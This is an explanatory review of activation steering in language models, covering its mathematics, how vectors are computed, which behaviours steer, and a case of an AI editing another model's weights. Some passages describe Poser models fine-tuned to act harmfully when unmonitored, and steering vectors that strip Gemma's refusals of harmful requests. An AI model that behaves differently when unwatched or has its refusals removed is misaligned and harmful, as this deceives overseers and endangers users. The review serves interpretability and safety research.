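# When activation steering along learned directions changes model behaviour, and when it does not

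## What does it mean to steer a model along a direction?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal numbers while it runs. An experimenter chooses a point partway through the computation, adds the vector there, and lets the rest run as usual. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, and added the difference back in while the model completed other text. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when run without the vector, and with a declaration of love when the vector was added.

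Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights), and an experimenter can switch it on and off. It also interests safety researchers because, if a trait such as dishonesty corresponds to a vector, they could in principle subtract that vector. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

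### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) illustrates the steps with the word "cat", which might become token number 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, and a stack of layers transforms the vector, mixing in information from the other tokens. The last step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

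The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Turner and colleagues steered, it is 1,600 numbers long. Layers do not replace the activation they receive; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It consists of the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed:

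$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $f_l$ is what layer $l$ computes. Part of each layer, called attention, also uses the streams of earlier tokens, which is how information moves from one token to later ones.

Steering takes advantage of this additive design. The experimenter simply makes one more addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, so a push in the middle of the model has a path to the output. It won't necessarily arrive with the same meaning every time. A fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it lands on and on the computation that follows, as Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, point out.

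The timing of the push also matters. A model processes the whole prompt during prefill, then writes the answer token by token during decoding. At each layer, attention needs a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every earlier token. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model stores these in a KV cache during prefill and reuses them during decoding instead of computing them again. A push can therefore affect later tokens even after the experimenter stops pushing, because the layers above the push compute their keys and values from the altered activation, and later tokens draw on those cached vectors. Serving software can also keep the cache for a stretch of opening text and reuse it when a new request begins the same way, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes as prefix caching. Experimenters must therefore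 choose whether to steer the prompt, the answer or both, and they have chosen differently.

### Concepts as directions

The usual justification for expecting an added vector to change one concept in the output and leave the rest intact comes from older work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives something close to the vector for "queen". That suggests gender has a direction (a vector considered without its length) in the space of word vectors. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general and to the activations inside a neural network.

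Researchers have stated the hypothesis in several ways, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that they still have no agreed formulation. Anthropic's interpretability team at first wrote that features, meaning roughly concepts, correspond to directions. It revised this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), because the old wording ran together two claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The team decided that the mathematical claim was the one it generally cared about. That claim has two parts:

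- Adding directions combines concepts. If a passage gives feedback in an informal style, its activation contains the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality.
- Greater length means greater intensity, or perhaps greater confidence. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.

In symbols, an activation that carries several concepts is

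$$h = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where each $w_i$ is a concept's direction and each $a_i$ is its intensity.

Steering relies on both parts. When we add $v$, we assume that a concept can be added to the sum without changing the other terms, and when we raise $\alpha$, we assume that a longer vector gives more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) builds steering vectors that violate each assumption and advises against relying on either.

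Steering can probably work even if little of the linear representation hypothesis is true. The strong version holds that models represent all features linearly, and the weak version holds that they represent some that way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. They object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed case was not among the "some". They propose that every claim specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the dataset.

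Whether a feature matches a direction in a model's activations can depend on how the feature is described. In one example, researchers used a linear classifier to read the colour of each stone from the activations of a small model trained on records of Othello games. The classifier was only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifier instead predicted whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

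Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the hypothesis by name, up from 11 in 2023, and found that a large share of the work in their survey assumes it to justify linear methods. Even if the hypothesis holds in general, someone who wants to steer, say, flattery at layer 13 of one model still needs to know whether flattery behaves linearly there, on the prompts in question.

### Reading and writing

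One can read a direction by measuring how far an activation extends along it, or write to it by moving the activation along it.

The standard instrument for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect some property from activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector $\theta$ and squashes the result into a probability:

$$p(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h)$$

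In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used such probes on LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They fitted one probe to each attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel) to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that probing the activations was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that the middle of the network contained information about truth and that much of it did not reach the text.

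Steering is the writing half, and a bit of algebra shows how easily the two halves get confused. Suppose an experimenter steers along the probe's own vector, adding $\alpha\theta$ to the activation. The probe's score becomes

$$\theta \cdot (h + \alpha\theta) = \theta \cdot h + \alpha \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

which is higher than before for any positive $\alpha$. The probe will therefore register more truthfulness at that layer every single time, whatever the model goes on to write. A higher probe score after steering is no evidence of success, and only the output can supply that evidence.

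Lee and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. Saying that a feature is linearly readable is a claim about how the model forms its representation, not about whether later computation uses the feature to produce the answer. A probe alone cannot establish that the feature is used, which requires intervening and observing the output. We call a direction predictive if activations along it reveal whether a behaviour will occur, and controlling if moving the activation along it changes the behaviour.

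A direction can both predict whether a model's answer is truthful and make its answers more truthful. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the attention heads with the most accurate probes, and the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off with helpfulness. A model can become more truthful by saying less, since an answer like "I have no comment" is never false.

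### Where the method came from

Image-generation researchers had been doing something similar for years, for instance by shifting a model's internal vectors along a direction that corresponds to smiles. Early attempts in language models were laborious, as Turner and colleagues recount. One system from 2020 used a separate classifier for each attribute to nudge the activations, and a method from 2022 ran a new optimisation for every steering vector. Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, avoids optimisation by running the model once on each of two prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

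Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention independently at around the same time. Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into representation reading and representation control. They presented it as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its neurons and circuits upwards. In their main worked example, they extracted a direction for honesty, used it to monitor models, and then used it to change how honestly the models answered.

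Later papers most often build on a version called contrastive activation addition. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) argued that a vector from a single pair of prompts was not robust to changes of prompt and did not work consistently across behaviours. They averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to cancel the noise. They tested this on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think). When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model with the sycophancy vector added called it a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

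Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use the contrastive method but acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it is unclear precisely why steering works.

### From one prompt to an agent

The experiments above on weddings, truthfulness and dessert all use single-pass tasks, in which the model receives one prompt, answers it once and stops. Many deployed models now run inside an agent scaffold instead, a prompt format and a loop that let the model call tools such as a web search, read the results and act again. In ReAct, a common scaffold, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Lumer and colleagues note that research assistants and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 tool calls or more in a session, and each call adds its own text, its results and the model's next reasoning to the context.

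Steering an agent adds the vector to activations that come from tool descriptions, formatting rules, search results, and a growing record of what the model has already done, all of which differ greatly from a chat prompt. Yet *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports that researchers choose the steering strength almost entirely on single chat prompts. Because the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to, a strength that works in chat may not have the same effect in an agent.

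There are three questions to ask about a steering vector. The first is whether adding it changes the model's behaviour at all. Braun reports that even vectors that work on average have effects that vary from prompt to prompt, and that they are unreliable for many behaviours. The second is whether pushing along a direction that predicts a behaviour also controls it. The third is whether an effect measured on single prompts persists when the model is calling tools, dozens of steps into a task.

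## How is a steering vector built and applied?

An experimenter usually starts with pairs of texts that differ in one trait and in as little else as possible. For sycophancy, both texts might answer a user who has shared a weak poem, one with lavish praise and the other with honest criticism. The experimenter runs the model on all the texts, records the activations at one layer and computes a vector from them. The experimenter then chooses a layer, a set of tokens and a strength, and adds the vector to the activations while the model runs on new prompts. Most steering methods add the vector at a given layer and token position, according to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The methods differ more in how they compute the vector.

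### A worked example

Suppose that activations were only three numbers long. The average activation is $(2, 1, 0)$ on texts with the trait and $(0, 1, -1)$ on texts without it. The mean-difference direction is then

$$v = (2, 1, 0) - (0, 1, -1) = (2, 0, 1)$$

The middle number has the same average in both groups, so $v$ leaves it alone. Now the model processes a new prompt and computes the activation $h = (1, 0, 2)$. Adding $v$ at strength 1.5 gives

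$$h' = h + 1.5v = (1, 0, 2) + (3, 0, 1.5) = (4, 0, 3.5)$$

The projection of an activation along $v$ measures how far it extends in that direction:

$$\mathrm{proj}(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert$, the length of $v$, is $\sqrt{5}$. The projection rises from $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.79$ to $11.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 5.14$, an increase of $1.5\sqrt{5}$, which would be the same for any other activation.

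Ablation removes whatever component the activation already has along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v = (1, 0, 2) - 0.8\,(2, 0, 1) = (-0.6, 0, 1.2)$$

Ablation removes an activation's component along $v$, so its projection onto $v$ becomes zero. The larger that component is, the more ablation removes, and an activation with no component along $v$ is unchanged. Adding $v$ tests whether the vector produces the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that component.

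Experimenters usually choose which layer to steer by trying several and keeping the one that works best on some test prompts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a theoretical argument for adding the vector to a layer's output instead of somewhere inside the layer. Experimenters also choose whether to steer the tokens in the prompt, the answer or both.

We can't interpret a strength without knowing how long the vector and the activations are. In the example, $h$ and $v$ both have length $\sqrt{5}$, so a strength of 1.5 gives a large push, one and a half times as long as the activation itself. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, a catalogue of experiments on an open-weight model from Alibaba, measures strength relative to the median activation length at the layer. It starts with a push 1.25 times that length and, if the reply is incoherent,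 retries at 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5.

### Four ways to compute the vector

The simplest method, which Turner and colleagues used for "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the activation on one prompt from the activation on another:

$$v = h(p^+) - h(p^-)$$

This calculation optimises nothing. Any other difference between the two prompts goes into the vector as well.

Contrastive activation addition averages the same subtraction over $n$ pairs:

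$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_i^+ - h_i^- \right)$$

The mean difference $v$ is the best single shift from one group to the other in the sense that it minimises the total squared distance between the shifted activations $h_i^- + v$ and their partners $h_i^+$. Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that every pair shares. If all the flattering texts are also longer than the critical ones, $v$ will partly represent length as well as flattery. A simple way to check the data is to test whether the individual differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ point in roughly the same direction. Braun found that steering was more reliable when they did.

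A third option is to use the weights of a linear probe. Training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the classification loss

$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p(h_i)) \right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a text with the trait and 0 for a text without it. This rewards telling the groups apart, which can give quite a different direction from the mean difference. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how much the numbers vary, separately and together), the ideal probe direction is

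$$\theta \propto \Sigma^{-1} (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group averages. In the three-number example, suppose that the numbers vary independently, the first with variance 4 and the third with variance 0.25. The probe then points along $(0.5, 0, 4)$. The mean difference lay mostly along the first number, but the probe relies almost entirely on the third, because the third is less noisy. That is sensible for classification, but the later layers may make more use of the first number.

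Gradient descent is the only one of the four methods that takes the model's output into account. The experimenter supplies prompts $x_i$ and target texts $y_i$, holds the model's weights fixed, and adjusts $v$ step by step to make the targets more probable:

$$\min_v \; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, v)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i, v)$ is the probability of the target when the model runs with $v$ added. Hewitt includes a KL divergence term in this objective. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and such a term normally keeps the vector from changing the model's outputs more than necessary. One can also train the vector to make an unwanted text less probable, or combine the two objectives.

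Some experimenters take steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to break activations down into a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary may not contain the direction they need. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different directions, and that one trained on a general text corpus failed to capture a chat model's refusal direction.

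### Which vectors steer best?

Im and Li (2025) complained in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that steering methods had not been evaluated consistently across tasks and datasets, which makes it hard to compare results from different papers.

Hewitt strongly favours gradient descent. Citing a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, and two earlier papers, Hewitt states that vectors trained this way steer better than mean differences while preserving text quality and avoiding crosstalk between behaviours. The note's title usefully separates the form of an intervention, such as adding a constant vector, from the method used to estimate that vector. If a mean-difference vector steers poorly, the reason may be a poor estimate, and a better constant vector may exist.

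The Poser testbed includes models fine-tuned to choose a harmful action when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them, and a harmless one otherwise. The Poser paper reports an attempt to control this choice with a mean-difference vector computed only from prompts on which the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting the vector made the models choose the harmful action. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes using gradient descent to train vectors for one of these models, each on a single harmless prompt. Adding the best vector turned harmless choices into harmful ones on 93.4% of test prompts, and subtracting it turned harmful choices into harmless ones on 83.4%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because gradient descent was given a target answer and the mean-difference method was not.

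When a vector is trained on a single example, the choice of example matters a great deal. The same researchers trained 24 vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, from refusing harmful requests. The best vector produced harmful answers to 96.9% of requests in a standard test set, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. The researchers suggest testing each vector on a few validation prompts before relying on it.

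The researchers also started Gemma's answers with falsehoods, such as the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The model would normally write "Just kidding!" and correct itself, but both gradient-trained and mean-difference vectors removed the phrase. To compare how natural the steered text was, the researchers measured how probable it was under a related model without chat training. Some of the gradient-trained vectors produced more probable text than the mean-difference vector did.

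Training a vector successfully is weak evidence that the model has a matching concept, because in Hewitt's experiments gradient descent found a single direction that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. A critic could argue that gradient descent finds whatever numbers happen to work, while a mean difference at least reflects something the model represents on ordinary text. Hewitt sees nothing especially natural about an average in a space with so many dimensions. Whether the model has a matching concept matters less to someone who only wants to change the output, provided that they test the vector at the strength they intend to use.

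Prompting is the other obvious alternative to steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AXBENCH*, to compare prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering, and found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. A Google DeepMind group separately tested Gemini 1.5 and found that trained steering vectors no longer improved on prompting for TruthfulQA. Steering is most worth using where prompting is likely to fail, such as when a model conceals what it would do if unmonitored.

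### Letting the activation set the strength

So far the push has been the same for every token, including tokens that don't need it. A more general formula lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + s(h)\, v$$

Ordinary steering sets $s(h)$ to a constant, and ablation sets it to $-(h \cdot v)/\lVert v \rVert^2$. Other options are to push only tokens whose projection falls below a threshold, or to make the strength a linear function of the activation, $s(h) = g \cdot h$. In the linear case, $v$ determines the direction in which the activation moves and $g$ determines how far. If $g = (0, 0, 0.5)$ in the example, the activation $(1, 0, 2)$ moves by exactly $v$, while $(1, 0, 0)$ does not move.

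This kind of steering attracted wide attention in November 2026, at first under another name. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

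*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes a small model whose main problem was getting stuck repeating the same few lines. On 93% of the MATH-500 problems, it reached the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer. To find a direction for looping, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of productive reasoning with a looping version of it. Astra then used the mean-difference method. It recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token, averaged the looping and productive texts separately, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a vector $u$.

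Astra built the push into the model's neurons. Besides attention, each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, with 3,584 neurons per layer in this model. For each token, neuron $j$ computes a number $m_j$ and adds $m_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. Astra edited those vectors in layers 15 and 19:

$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \beta\, (u \cdot w_j)\, u$$

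At $\beta = 1$ this ablates the looping direction from what the neuron writes. At $\beta = 6$ a neuron that used to add some amount of $u$ subtracts five times that amount. Astra tested several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, $\beta = 1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\beta = 2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $\beta = 3$ | 48% |
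| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\beta = 6$ | 55% |

The random-direction control matters here, since almost any disturbance might conceivably knock a model out of a loop. It barely helped.

If we add up the changes to all the edited neurons in a layer, the total effect on the residual stream $x$ is

$$x' = x + (g \cdot m)\, u, \qquad g_j = -\beta\, (u \cdot w_j)$$

where $m$ lists the activities of the neurons and $g_j$ is zero for every neuron that Astra left alone. This is a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego made this argument in a post by ZhiW (2026), *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They concluded that Astra had behaved like a clever researcher applying known steering techniques. They also improved on the edit by keeping the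 direction and training the vector that sets the strength.

To make the edit, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text. The MIT group had described the edit as native weight editing, and Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that readers could take this to mean that Astra worked just by looking at raw weights. Barry calculates that finding the direction took 15 minutes of about ten hours of work, while choosing the neurons and the size of the edit took about eight hours.

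Much of that search was unnecessary. Barry chose $g$ by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The program was set up to find a small $g$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ by at least a set amount and barely moves productive tokens. With Astra's direction and only eight neurons per layer, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test.

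### Why use synthetic texts?

ZhiW and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts were a substantially more effective source for the direction than Qwen's real outputs. This is likely because each looping synthetic text repeats the reasoning of its productive partner, so the topic largely cancels in the subtraction. In real outputs, the looping tokens come late in very long answers and the productive ones come earlier, so the difference between their averages also reflects position in the text, and probably the subject matter of the problems the model got stuck on.

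Real outputs can still give a usable direction. Barry labelled tokens in the model's own answers with a simple repetition detector, took the mean difference, and fitted the strengths with the linear program. This method scored 47.8% on MATH-500, four points below the result with Astra's direction, but did slightly better on instruction following (60.4% against 59.7%). Refitting the strengths may have compensated for a less precise direction. Matched pairs are so easy to write that there seems little reason not to use them, but their advantage in Barry's results is smaller than the San Diego group suggests in its summary.

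### Is a varying strength necessary?

Adding fixed vectors to this model's activations can raise its accuracy substantially. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradient descent to fine-tune a tiny share of the model's weights (140 to 139,750) on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The largest gradients fell on channels in the first three layers whose values hardly change from token to token. A changed weight multiplied by a nearly constant value adds a nearly constant amount, so an edit confined to those channels is ordinary steering. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model and matching the accuracy of such an edit.

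The comparison with Astra depends on how long the model may write. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model solved 52.1% of the problems with Astra's edit in Syed's reproduction, and about 46% with Syed's strongest edits. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved 6.7% with Astra's edit and 39.5% with Syed's. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength gave 62.2% at the longer limit, so the two probably fix partly different faults. The edits differ in layers and training as well as in whether their strength varies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the strength.

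Neither edit shows that steering can teach a model mathematics. Astra's edit to Qwen removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, but failed.

Editing weights and steering activations can often produce similar effects. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives conditions under which steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning to a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) convert steering vectors into edits of individual components. They argue that a uniform push does unnecessary damage because a small subset of components governs many behaviours. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of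 weight changes from the other. The resulting edits often generalised further than activation steering.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

Every MLP neuron already adds a fixed vector $w_j$ at a strength $m_j$ that depends on the context, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model itself switches on and off. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, their work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, they steered open-weight models with these vectors, using no labelled examples or further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the output. The chosen vectors steered about as well as trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained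 on labelled examples.

Interpretability researchers had largely moved away from single neurons, partly because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire, which matters because a neuron can write the same thing in response to unrelated inputs. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the name "John", which an automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly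 the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to add the vector somewhere other than its original layer.

Pushing a single neuron usually doesn't change a model's behaviour dramatically. The Neuron Persona Library pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. The catalogue covers only that one question, and strong pushes made the replies unstable. About a third changed when the same prompts were batched differently. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that were rerun appeared again.

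## Which behaviours can be steered on single prompts?

On single prompts, steering works well for some behaviours, such as how formal or how extraverted an answer sounds, and badly for others, such as writing in rhyme or impersonating Marie Curie. For many behaviours, it has the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on a large minority of prompts. Results can also depend on the test, because some vectors change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions without changing what it writes.

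### Averages hide prompts that move the wrong way

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts as well. They applied contrastive activation addition to two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One set asks whether the model would rather have a small reward now or a larger one later. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers:

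$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score a model computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope steerability.

Steerability varied widely from prompt to prompt within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the prompts, meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had shuffled the options so that the desired answer was A as often as B, yet some vectors worked much better when it was A and others when it was B. Correcting for the model's starting preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias, because the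 bias is in how far the vector moves the answer.

The vectors generalised fairly well to prompts with an added instruction for or against the behaviour, though usually with a weaker effect. They generalised best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Changing the type of training prompt did not make steering reliable on single prompts in tests on Llama 2. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types on 36 multiple-choice datasets. The types differed in whether the text already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and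 none clearly beat the others. But with every type, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on many test prompts, about a third overall and between 3% and 50% for individual datasets.

Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with different prompt types, and the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. The cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. So two nearly perpendicular vectors can shift the same answers by similar amounts.

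Which token the activations are recorded at seems to matter more than the wording around it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the activations and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Average success was 0.476 with activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and 0.198 with activations averaged over the answer alone. Comparing the seven prompt types couldn't reveal a difference like this, because the activations always came from the answer letter or the token just before it.

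Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found a similar dependence when models wrote full answers. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and preference for immediate rewards. A judge model scored the answers, and they excluded settings where more than a few of the 32 answers were incoherent. Without steering, scores averaged about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the best layer, they averaged 0.95 with vectors from the last prompt token, 0.89 with vectors averaged over the answer, and 0.71 with vectors from the last answer token.

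Those high scores suggest that some behaviours have looked unsteerable only because of the settings. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors averaged over the answer raised the survival-instinct score only from 0.39 to 0.45, while vectors from the last prompt token raised it to 0.99. Tan and colleagues could not reliably steer models' preference for immediate rewards. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and strengths up to 10, and raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's multiple-choice answers that showed this preference from 24% to 98%. The two studies also used different models, so the search over settings may not explain the whole improvement.

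### Personalities, personas and formatting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in free text. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. As a baseline, they told the same model to act out the behaviour.

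| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and formatting, steering worked well for double spacing but was often worse than prompting for capital letters.

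Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions, such as making it sound anxious, but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible for public figures, which did worst both in the table and in a separate experiment on steering strength. It is less convincing for persona archetypes such as pirates and vegans. Their peak scores in the strength experiment were among the highest and exceeded those of personality traits, although they ranked below those traits in the table. Their low average may therefore be due more to the choice of strength than to missing knowledge.

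*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on smaller models, with 1.42 million steered answers across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently. Only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These rates seem to pool all the steering strengths, many of them far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength should do better.

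Steering succeeded least often for narrow surface features, such as emojis or upper case, with a success rate of 7% to 15%. The rate was 13% to 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 13% to 27% for personas and topics. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that steering vectors capture surface features less well than abstract ones.

Work on writing preferences suggests a different dividing line. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 preferences from two models and tuned the layer and strength for each. The following were among the ten most effective in both models:

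- bullet points
- step-by-step structure
- formal tone and informal tone
- rhetorical questions
- capitals for emphasis

Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences, question-and-answer structure, third-person narration and the style of a tweet were among the ten least effective in both. Several of the successes are surface features. According to Subbiah and colleagues, the successes affect the text as a whole and fit the way models already tend to write. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token is a poor way to produce it.

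Even a well-tuned vector can have a weaker effect when the task changes. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then gave the steered models source documents and asked for 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in the summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly, while tweet style became stronger, perhaps because a summary is already short. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since the two settings used different judge models and scales.

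People usually have more than one preference, but applying two vectors at once lowered average trait expression by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method used to combine them. With four vectors, most methods left no sign of the traits in the summaries and emails.

### Can we predict which behaviours will steer?

Testing a vector properly means generating and judging many answers at many settings, so a cheap way to predict success would be valuable. One predictor is agreement among the differences between paired training activations. Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the two groups of training activations are well separated along the steering vector. They measure this with the discriminability index:

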